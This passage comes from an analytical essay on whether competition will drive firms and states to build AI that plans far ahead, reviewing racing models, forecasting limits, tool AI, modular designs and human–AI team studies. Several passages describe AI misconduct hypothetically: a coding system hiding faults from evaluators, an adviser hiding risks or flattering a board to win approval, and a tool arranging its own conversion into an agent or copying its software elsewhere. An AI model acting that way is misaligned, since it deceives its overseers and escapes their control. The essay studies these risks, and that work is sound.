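Rivals can also respond to each other as a race unfolds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Each firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the hazard of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain mutual restraint. When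 it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, racing and restraint are both possible. With *g* = ½, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to keep it racing. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result that knowledge increases the danger, because their teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when a rival sprints.

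Gan estimates how much competition might shorten the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would race that fast. The model is therefore better evidence about what a common rule might change than about how strongly labs compete.

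Two RAND reports consider other incentives. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, accounts for the returns that states earn before anyone reaches general AI. These returns could lead a state to keep building even if general AI itself looked too dangerous. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

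In most of these newer models, competitors who show restraint still build the technology, but later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cautious firms keep advancing at the same pace as safety. In Gan's, coordinated labs finish 51 months later than racing labs. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when both states pause, one still eventually wins, safely. These results undermine the claim that rivals must race, but they don't show whether rivals could agree never to build the technology.

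### What selection would favour

Most of these models treat capability as a single quantity, so they don't distinguish a system that plans ten years ahead from one that writes software quickly. Neither does Dafoe's mechanism, which favours whatever wins. It would favour long-term planners in particular only if planning further ahead was what won, rivals couldn't get the same advantage more easily, and the gain arrived while the planner was still competing.

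This last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a battery firm run by a long-term planner shrinks by 5% a year for three years while it invests, then grows by 20% a year. A rival whose AI plans only a few months ahead grows by 10% a year throughout. If they start at the same size, the planner's firm is 36% smaller than its rival after three years and doesn't overtake it until the ninth year. Before then, the planner's lenders may lose patience, or the rival may buy the planner's firm.

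Selection also has few results to act on when strategies are slow, since a firm can complete only three ten-year strategies in thirty years. Rivals can copy only what they can see. They will notice that a competitor's AI answers customers in seconds, but not that a contract the competitor signed this year is part of a plan for year eight.

The Prussian general staff shows that competition can spread an institution devoted to planning. But the war of 1866 lasted seven weeks, so other governments quickly learned who had planned better. Few corporate strategies are proved right or wrong so clearly and so early.

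Military competition can also reward qualities other than long-term planning, such as low price and speed. NDU Press (2020) described small, smart and cheap weapons that challenge much more expensive ones. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, criticises American dependence on crewed ships and aircraft, and on missiles that cost millions of dollars and are made only in hundreds or thousands a year. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said he expected AI adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. A cheap drone, or a program that blocks an intrusion within milliseconds, needs very little foresight. Someone still has to decide years in advance which drones to build, but a human could do that instead of an AI.

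A defender of long-term planners could reply that they have one lasting advantage, which is that they try to survive. An owner who reinvests every profit will eventually be richer than an equally successful one who spends it all, and may control most of the market after several decades. But reinvestment doesn't require a planner. An index fund can reinvest its dividends for fifty years by following a fixed rule, without predicting anything. A planner would beat that rule only if it could tell which investments will do well many years from now.

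## The view that the future is too unpredictable for better planning to pay much

Barak and Edelman doubt that any planner, however intelligent, could pick long-term investments much better than well-advised people can. Their 2022 essay is about whether AI might escape human control, not whether companies will build it. But they argue that AI could take control only if long-term planners were far more powerful than other AI. They doubt that long-term planners would have this advantage, and their reasons also count against the incentive argument.

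### What the essay compares

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning across large scales of time, complexity and numbers of people. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is long-term. Winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that can carry a given load, and choosing the shares that will do best next week are short-term. Short-term AI includes tool AI as well as systems that drive cars or make trades.

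A bridge may stand for a century, but engineers can test the design before building it. The distinction therefore depends partly on how soon people can judge the work. One reader of the essay objected that science also needs long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but its usefulness wasn't obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Mathematicians could check the finished proof, but choosing that line of research took foresight.

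Barak and Edelman say AI could take control only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a company or country that used only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. They mainly dispute the second. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will far outperform people in many fields and that some systems may carry out strategies lasting years. But they argue that the people competing with those systems would have powerful short-term AI to help them.

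At the human-led battery firm, an AI adviser might recommend selling one product at a loss to gain market share. The directors could understand the reason and later check whether market share had risen. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that it couldn't explain briefly, just as a chess program might sacrifice its queen for reasons found only in an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The firm would have to trust the AI, and might gain nothing if it abandoned the strategy halfway. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would accept this, since even the performance of human chief executives is hard to judge. They also note that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so an AI that found a good strategy might be able to explain it to the directors, who could stay in charge.

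However, the second hypothesis is stronger than the incentive argument needs. It requires long-term AI to dominate its competitors, but a battery maker would buy a planner that raised profits by 3% after costs. If Barak and Edelman are right, firms could survive without long-term planners, but some might still want them.

### How fast foresight runs out

Barak and Edelman argue that being better at processing information helps less the further ahead one plans. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days. Further ahead, their forecasts drift towards the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to follow a similar pattern, and also cite forecasting research and the test scores of chief executives.

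A simple model shows how quickly the returns could diminish. Suppose a forecaster's error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* months, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*. The forecast then stays useful for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) months.

If the forecaster measures the present *k* times more accurately, the starting error falls to *e*/*k* and *T* grows by *d* × log₂ *k*. If errors double every month, measuring the present 1,000 times more accurately adds only about ten months of foresight, and adding another ten months would require a further thousandfold improvement.

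| Improvement in measuring the present | Extra foresight if errors double weekly | If they double monthly | If they double yearly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 3.3 weeks | 3.3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 weeks | 10 months | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 weeks | 20 months | 20 years |

The last column is much more favorable to long-term planning, since ten extra years would cover the battery firm's whole strategy. The value of planning therefore depends heavily on how fast errors grow, which varies among the things a firm has to predict. The price of cobalt might become unpredictable within weeks, but the number of 40-year-olds in 2046 is much easier to predict because those people are already 20.

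In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy called their argument a misuse of chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, small errors eventually make knowledge of the starting point useless for forecasting, and the system settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it began. But Kosoy pointed out that wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time without settling into such a pattern, so it may be possible to plan far ahead. Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. He added that complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise.

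Plans can be fragile in a similar way. A plan that works only if 20 independent guesses are all correct, each with a 90% chance, has a 12% chance of success. A plan that depends on three such guesses has a 73% chance. Barak's reply is convincing about trends that everyone can see, because the human-led firm also knows that the population is ageing. It is less convincing if there are slow, predictable patterns that only a very capable AI would notice, and the exchange offers little evidence about how many exist.

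### When looking further makes plans worse

Looking further ahead can even make a plan worse. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies planners that must learn how their world works from limited data. Such a planner multiplies a reward *t* steps away by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1, so its horizon is roughly 1/(1 − *γ*) steps. A *γ* of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps, and 0.99 gives a hundred.

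The researchers generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and two possible actions. They scored every plan with *γ* set to 0.99, but let the planner use a lower value to choose its actions. The planner learned about each world from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. On average, it did best with a *γ* between about 0.4 and 0.65, which means looking only two or three steps ahead, even though the score counted rewards about a hundred steps away. The best value rose as the planner got more data.

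The explanation is overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, so a world with ten states and two actions has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies. If the planner knows the rewards and cares only about the next one, the same policy is best however the world moves between states. If it looks far enough ahead, at least 256 policies could be best, depending on how the world moves. With so many candidates and so little data, a bad policy can easily look like the best one.

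Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best possible one. If *R* is the largest reward per step, *g* is the *γ* used for scoring and *n* is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state, then with high probability

loss ≤ *R*(*g* − *γ*) / ((1 − *g*)(1 − *γ*)) + 2*R*/(1 − *γ*)² × √(*L*/2*n*),

where *L* grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The first term is the price of short-sightedness, and it disappears when *γ* equals *g*. The second is the price of ignorance, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies 1/(1 − *γ*)² by 100. Because the data appear under a square root, it would take at least 10,000 times as many observations to bring the second term back down. This is a worst-case limit, so real planners may need less.

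A firm that has completed three ten-year strategies has very little data of this kind. But the result also gives better-informed planners a reason to look further ahead. In another experiment, the planner had an accurate model of a simulated world but could try out only a limited number of possible futures before each move. The best planning depth increased as that number rose from 5,000 to 100,000. A more capable AI might therefore benefit from planning further ahead than its human rivals, if it understood the business better.

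Recent work has found similar limits. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon on four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the usual six made results 9% to 86% worse on three of the tasks. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an "effective planning horizon" for deciding when to charge and discharge batteries, beyond which even perfect information about the future adds no profit. But a planner can vary its horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes one that adjusts how far it looks ahead according to how accurate its model is in each situation. A battery firm could similarly plan its factories ten years ahead and its cobalt purchases ten weeks ahead.

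### Correcting course, controlling events and winning narrowly

A planner can pursue a ten-year aim without foreseeing ten years of events, because it can correct its course. If errors double every month, a ten-month-old forecast has about 1,000 times its original error, but a firm that takes fresh measurements every month never works with more than twice the original error. The planner in *HaM-World* corrects its course this way, choosing a short sequence of actions and then planning again after each new observation.

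Frequent correction is a good answer to the claim that long-term plans are hopeless, but it also makes long foresight less valuable, because a rival that looks only a few months ahead and corrects just as often may do nearly as well. Foresight is most useful for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as building a plant, and directors usually have time to consider those.

A planner can also make the future more predictable. Instead of forecasting the price of lithium, the battery firm could sign a ten-year contract at a fixed price or buy a mine. It could also save cash, which would be useful whatever happened. However, people already do all this, and how well it works depends heavily on the firm's existing money and influence. An AI chief executive would have to choose such deals better than directors with good AI advisers. Its rivals would also try to control events, which could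 make the market less predictable for everyone.

Supporters of long-term planners might reply that a small advantage is enough. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may be able to choose a better time to attack. But a small advantage usually shows only over many contests. Suppose better foresight lets one side win 53% of the time. That side is almost certain to win more often than it loses over 10,000 trades, but it has only about a 54% chance of winning at least two out of three ten-year strategies.

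A small advantage can still be worth paying for when the prize is large. If the winner of a contest gets $10 billion, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 53% is worth $300 million on average. This supports premise 1 more than premise 4, because a company might pay a lot for the planner while a rival survived for decades without one.

### Learning from rare successes

Barak and Edelman also thought that long-term planners would be hard to train by reinforcement learning. If the reward comes only at the end and any step can lead to a dead end, long attempts almost never succeed, which leaves the system with few successes to learn from. With a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 gets through 1,000.

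The essay therefore expected the most powerful systems to learn from short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, and to learn relatively little on the job. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens, or pieces of words, in a year. An AI might train on a trillion, which would take the worker 500,000 years to read. (The essay says 5 million, which is ten times too many.)

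Barak and Edelman argued that a system trained this way has no particular reason to develop long-term goals. Their example is a text that repeats the word "blah". After about ten repetitions the next word is easy to predict, so a model trained to maximize its total score over a long text might write "blah" forever, because the later good scores would outweigh a few bad ones at the start. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

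One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay replied that developers could lengthen an AI's planning horizon without meaning to. Suppose they reward a coding system for how well its software runs in the first hour, and it learns to hide faults for that long. If they find the faults a month later and train the system to avoid them, they are now rewarding it for results over a month. The system may stop creating faults, or it may learn to hide them for longer, which would lengthen its horizon.

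The survival calculation is also less discouraging if mistakes become rarer or can be repaired. If the chance of a fatal mistake falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, 37% of attempts survive 1,000 steps. A system that still makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, does equally well. If developers can instead check the result every 100 steps and restart from the last good point, a system with the original 1% error rate needs about 27 attempts at 100-step stages, on average, to complete all 1,000 steps. This approach suits software, where developers can save earlier versions and run tests at each stage, better than a ten-year business strategy, which has few such tests and no earlier version to restore.

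### What has changed since 2022

Reinforcement learning has moved well beyond the "very limited success" outside games that Barak and Edelman described in 2022. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In the survival calculation, a tenfold increase in task length at the same success rate means that the chance of a fatal mistake at each step has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The analysis forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending.

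Barak's later essay, *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), gives figures for a rough test of the calculation. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26 minutes, and 50% of the time on tasks that take 2 hours and 17 minutes. If GPT-5 had made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% success on the shorter tasks would imply only about 31% on the longer ones. It did better, perhaps because it caught some of its own mistakes, though differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length could also contribute.

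These results undermine Barak and Edelman's doubts about training AI on long tasks, but not their main claim about foresight. Barak and Edelman would still count most of this work as short-term, because a finished program either meets its requirements or doesn't. More reliable steps help a system finish a long job, but don't help it predict the price of lithium in 2036.

Barak, who now works on OpenAI's alignment team as well as at Harvard, accepted in the 2025 essay that the length of tasks AI can handle would keep doubling, and assumed a doubling every six months for simplicity. Barak also thought that models do worse on messy real work than on tests, a gap called the "messiness tax", but was not convinced that this slows their progress. If AI could handle real tasks only one-eighth as long as test tasks, its use on messy work would be delayed by three doublings, or 18 months, but not prevented.

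The same essay suggests that an AI that could handle tasks of a certain size might be able to do the work of any group of people for any length of time, because people divide long projects into pieces that take a day, a month or a quarter. Barak believes that even Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's last theorem for seven years, broke the problem into intermediate results. If the suggestion is right, a company could get years of useful work from AI without a system that planned years ahead, provided someone chose the right pieces.

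In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that AI was still improving exponentially, perhaps faster than before, and that models had shown no very significant scheming, so people could have models monitor one another. Barak has compared this arrangement to having many employees who can check each other's work, and said it would change if models had the same persistent long-term goals in every role, or if developers replaced the many models with a single system that has the full context and talks to everyone. Barak thinks the second would be a bad idea. An AI chief executive that had all the information about its company and dealt with all its staff would come close to such a system, and the company would lose much of the protection it gets from separate systems checking each other.

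## The view that advisers and specialised systems can do the job

Barak's preference for many separate models over one system with the full context has a longer history. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI should give advice and let people act on it. Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 dividing the work among many systems with limited tasks, and in 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. If a battery firm could get a good ten-year strategy in one of these ways, it would have less reason to buy a long-term planner, and premises 2 and 3 of the incentive argument would be in doubt.

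### Tools, services and a scientist

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts part of Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI agents escaping human control. Karnofsky points out that Google Maps has no "utility", or measure of success, that it tries to maximise. Karnofsky thought much more capable software could work the same way. If directors asked it where to build a plant, it would recommend a site and show what was likely to happen along the way and which other sites came close.

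Such a tool would do superb analysis for a firm or a finance ministry, but it would not negotiate with the landowner, or notice in year three that the plan was failing unless someone asked. It would also be no use for decisions that must be made in milliseconds, and Gwern replied that tool users would lose to faster rivals. Complicated tools are also harder to understand than a map. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, and a viewer who saw all of its workings would have learned little about why it favoured a particular film.

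*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls the second proposal "Comprehensive AI Services". A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a battery casing, with limited time and materials. The services can become comprehensive because some of them develop new services. If a battery firm needs software to model Chilean water law and none exists, the development services build it. Together, the services could eventually do everything a general AI could, without any one system pursuing a goal across all of them.

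Drexler's main example of planning is engineering design. One program talks with people about what they want, another turns their wishes into technical specifications, and a third generates designs, simulates them, scores them and tries again. Human engineers organise the work in much the same way. Drexler argues that a single agent would have to do all these tasks too, so putting them inside one system only hides the complexity.

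Drexler also distinguishes participating in a process, which may delay it, from setting its objectives or monitoring it for trouble, which people can do from outside. This partly answers Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law, because only participation adds human time to each cycle. But Drexler makes the point about research on basic AI technology, and expects many applications that affect the world directly to need extensive human involvement.

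Drexler thinks the quality of a strategic decision matters more than its speed. Missile defence and financial trading reward quick reactions, so competition will push people to hand them to machines. But a strategy lasts for years and can include fast responses that people have approved in advance. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader with little time could choose one by instinct. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

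This is a strong reply to premise 2 when leaders can judge the options. It is weaker for strategies whose merits no leader can see, which Barak and Edelman compared to a chess program's queen sacrifice. Drexler also accepts that people could use comprehensive services to build a general agent, so the services would make such an agent easier to build even while reducing the need for one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want to stop the system from acquiring goals, partly by training it on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world. They also suggest limiting it to counterfactual questions. A system rewarded for accuracy might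 learn to make forecasts that cause their own success, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts the run that ruins it. A counterfactual question avoids this by asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence.

Scientists could use the Scientist AI in their research, and developers could use it to block dangerous actions by other AI systems or to design safer ones. A firm could ask how likely a new plant is to make a profit by 2036, and a defence ministry could ask how likely a blockade is to lead to war. Each would still need people to think of the plans and an organisation to carry them out. But a programmer could have one program propose thousands of plans, the Scientist AI score them, and another program carry out the highest-scoring one. Together, the three would form a planner, even though Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI not to be one.

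### A company made of modules

Carlsmith's modular chief executive works in much the same way. Separate systems generate plans, forecast earnings, and check legality and ethics, while a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

At the battery firm, the generator might first propose buying both of the firm's main rivals. The earnings forecast is excellent, but the legality module estimates only a 4% chance of approval, so the software discards the plan. The next-best plan is to build three recycling plants. The fourth module assigns one system to compare sites, another to draft loan applications and another to prepare permit applications. If a town refuses a permit, the generator runs again with the refusal added to its inputs.

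None of these modules is trying to raise the firm's earnings. The predictor, for example, only has to be accurate, whether its forecast is good or bad for the firm. But Carlsmith concludes that the combination does plan in pursuit of long-term earnings, as the designers intended when they put the modules together.

A system can draw on broad knowledge without being a general AI. A good earnings forecast may draw on chemistry, mining law, elections and fashion, but the module that makes it only has to produce a forecast. Drexler makes a similar point about translation, which benefits from broad knowledge of the world even if the system only translates. A company planner could likewise use information about almost everything and still be able only to plan. So premise 3 is probably false as a claim about what planning requires.

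The easiest way to build the four modules today, though, might be to give one general language model four sets of instructions. The leading AI companies sell models that handle code, contracts and marketing, whereas Drexler expected components to be specialised because designing a computer chip and designing an aircraft call for different methods. A firm that used one of these general models would be planning with a broadly capable AI because it was cheap and available, as in Carlsmith's example of the flammable tables. But the firm's demand for strategy would not explain why the developer had built the model, since the developer could already sell it for other work.

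Separate modules also give people a place to intervene. The directors could approve each plan before the fourth module assigns any tasks, which would help catch the legality module's errors. Suppose the generator produces 100,000 plans, 20,000 of them illegal, and the legality module wrongly passes one illegal plan in a thousand. About 20 illegal plans would get through, and if breaking the law is profitable, one of them may well have the best earnings forecast of all the remaining plans. A lawyer could catch the error by reading only the winning plan.

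Carlsmith agrees that human involvement could be a useful check but, like Gwern, expects growing pressure to remove it. Carlsmith also notes that human involvement may make no difference if it doesn't really constrain what the system does. For example, a board might approve every plan within a minute.

### Advice and influence

A system that only gives advice can still have a lot of influence, and how much depends partly on how its developers score the advice. Drexler distinguishes advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result *if the client accepts it*. The table shows three reports an AI adviser could give a board, assuming the firm gains nothing if the board rejects the plan.

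| Report | Profit if the board accepts | Chance of acceptance | Expected profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good plan, risks stated | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| Same plan, risks hidden | $10 million | 90% | $9 million |
| Weaker plan that flatters the board | $6 million | 95% | $5.7 million |

If developers reward the adviser for expected profit, it scores highest by hiding the risks, and even the flattering report scores higher than the honest one. If they reward it only for profit after acceptance, the two reports on the good plan score the same, so the adviser gains nothing by deceiving the board. Drexler warns, however, that competition may favour the wrong kind of adviser, because customers may prefer advice that appeals to them, just as readers often choose news stories that are exciting but false.

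Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the *Racing to the Precipice* model, argued that a tool could even recommend its own conversion into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, the owner asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable one. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might do this less openly, by copying the tool's software into another system or by arranging for the owner to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

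Readers of the post disagreed about how far this applies to real software. One pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells, and argued that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would have no use for an agent that never stops. Another replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. A different critic expected future tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents, and thought it futile to speculate about the failures of a system nobody had defined. A defender of the argument accepted that it was certain only in a toy example, and that applying it to the real world would take much more work.

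The argument also assumes that an agent would do better than the directors would with the tool's advice, since otherwise becoming an agent wouldn't be the best plan. This is roughly premise 2, which the advisers' side disputes. If it is true, the directors have a reason to switch to an agent whether or not the tool suggests it. Drexler's scoring rule wouldn't stop the tool from suggesting the switch, because that plan might be the most profitable one if accepted. But the rule would remove the reward for disguising the suggestion, and the directors could refuse it.

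Another reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seemed like a good idea at the time. This could happen without any scheming by the tool, and something similar has happened since 2022. Developers let chatbots search the web, then run code, then work through long tasks with little supervision. A battery firm could likewise let its adviser reorder supplies, then choose suppliers, then sign contracts.

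### Do people with AI keep up with AI alone?

All of these proposals are easier to defend if people who work with AI can match an AI that works alone. In chess, people with computers did better than computers alone for a time. Garry Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess in 1998, but when both played with computers a month later, they drew 3–3, because the programs caught the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would have punished. In 2005 two amateurs who were unusually good at directing the programs used three computers to win an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with their own computers. Within a few years, as Gwern describes, human mistakes were deciding many of the games.

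A little arithmetic shows how a useful partner can become a burden without getting any worse. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's recommendation is right. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, but also spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Then

chance that the team is right = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

and the reviewer improves on the AI alone only if *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *f*). If the reviewer corrects half of the AI's mistakes and spoils 5% of its good recommendations, the limit is about 91%. An AI that is right 80% of the time rises to 86% with the reviewer's help, but one that is right 98% of the time falls to 94%.

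In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also tended to lose on decision tasks, while creative tasks looked more promising. The result for decisions counts against Drexler's proposal, in which leaders choose from a list of options. But the experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, and most of the tasks were much narrower than corporate strategy.

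More recent studies mostly compare people who have AI with people who don't, or people who have different AI models. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier METR trial found a 20% slowdown when experienced open-source developers used the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but developers increasingly declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think this probably makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt these figures.

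METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study from November in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This supports the advisers' side, because it suggests that people can benefit from better AI without leaving the process. But the study compares people using one model with people using another, so it can't show how much the people contributed.

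Ordinary work may benefit less. An American export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and until 1 July developers who had used it went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard found that the change barely affected how much of their code they merged into their projects. Starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference than the choice of model. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so the developers may have lost less. Or they may have needed just as long as before to decide what to build and to review each other's code. If so, the human part of the process was already limiting its speed, as Gwern's argument predicts.

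Other tests leave the AI to work alone. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models in a contest to minimise the training a small language model needs. The best model, Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and the next best, Opus 5, closed 53.6%. The runs lasted up to eight days, and Prime Intellect chose the contest partly for its quick feedback, which a ten-year strategy lacks. No human–AI team worked under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have helped.

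There is more direct evidence that AI still benefits from human judgement. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

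In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) separated choosing a research question from designing a study to answer it. They found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Company directors could likewise decide which markets matter and leave AI systems to work out how to enter them. This division of work may not last, however. According to broader analyses that Hall and Myers mention, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

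## Does planning far ahead pay for people, firms and governments?

If people choose the direction and leave the rest to AI, the argument for having AI do that as well depends on how much a better long-term choice is worth. Firms, forecasters and armies have long made such choices, and their records are the best available test of premise 1, the claim that planning far ahead in open-ended tasks brings rewards.

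### Firms that plan

In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, George, Walker and Monster (2019) combined 31 studies of companies and public bodies. Strategic planning here means analysing an organisation and its surroundings, setting goals and drawing up plans to reach them. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If planning and performance both follow a bell curve, the organisation that plans more will perform better in about 57% of randomly chosen pairs. The link was about as strong in government as in business.

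Some of that link may come from the way researchers collected the data. Most of the studies took both measures from a single source, such as one survey, and a manager who is proud of the firm's planning may also overrate its results. Studies with more than one source found a significantly weaker link. For these studies, the regression by George and colleagues implies a correlation of only about 0.11 between American companies' formal planning and their financial results. At that correlation, the better planner of two companies would have the better financial results about 54% of the time. Two tests for publication bias, journals' tendency to favor positive results, disagreed.

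A larger meta-analysis by Maik Hamann, Oliver Halw and Thomas Guenther covers 183 samples. It also found a positive correlation, and manufacturers benefited more than other firms, according to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023). That makes sense if planning is most useful to companies that build expensive plants. But *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research* describes the field's results as mixed and inconsistent.

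A correlation also can't show that planning causes success, since profitable firms can more easily afford a planning department. These studies mostly measure how formally or thoroughly a firm plans, not how far ahead. A firm with a detailed one-year plan would score higher than one whose founder has a twenty-year vision but no written plan.

In a 2017 report on 615 listed American companies, the consultancy McKinsey tried to measure more directly how far ahead firms plan. It classed a firm as long-term if, for example, it invested heavily and didn't repeatedly beat its quarterly earnings targets by just a cent or two. Between 2001 and 2014, the long-term firms' revenue grew 47% more than the other firms' and their earnings grew 36% more. McKinsey sells strategic advice to executives, so it benefits if they believe that strategy pays. The bigger problem is that success could produce the same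 signs, because a company whose products sell well has money to invest and no need to scrape past a target. The economist Steven Kaplan has also pointed out that critics have accused American companies of short-termism since about 1980, yet profits haven't collapsed as they should have if the critics were right.

Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) found a better way to separate cause from correlation. They studied shareholder votes on whether to tie executives' pay to long-term results. A company where such a proposal wins 50.5% of the vote is probably very similar to one where it wins 49.5%, so any later difference between them is likely to come from the proposal. Companies where the proposals narrowly passed later had higher market value and better operating performance than those where they narrowly failed.

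This is good evidence that firms benefit from patience, at least when their shareholders are worried enough to call a vote. It isn't evidence that they benefit from foresight, because the executives may have already known which research projects were worthwhile and had too little reason to fund them. A battery firm with that problem could fix it by changing its directors' contracts, which is much easier than buying an AI strategist.

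### How accuracy falls with distance

Planning ten years ahead requires some idea of what the world will be like then. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades asking experts for political and economic forecasts, mostly one to five years ahead. The forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. Specialists struggled to beat either experts from other fields or a simple rule that assumed events would keep happening at their usual rate.

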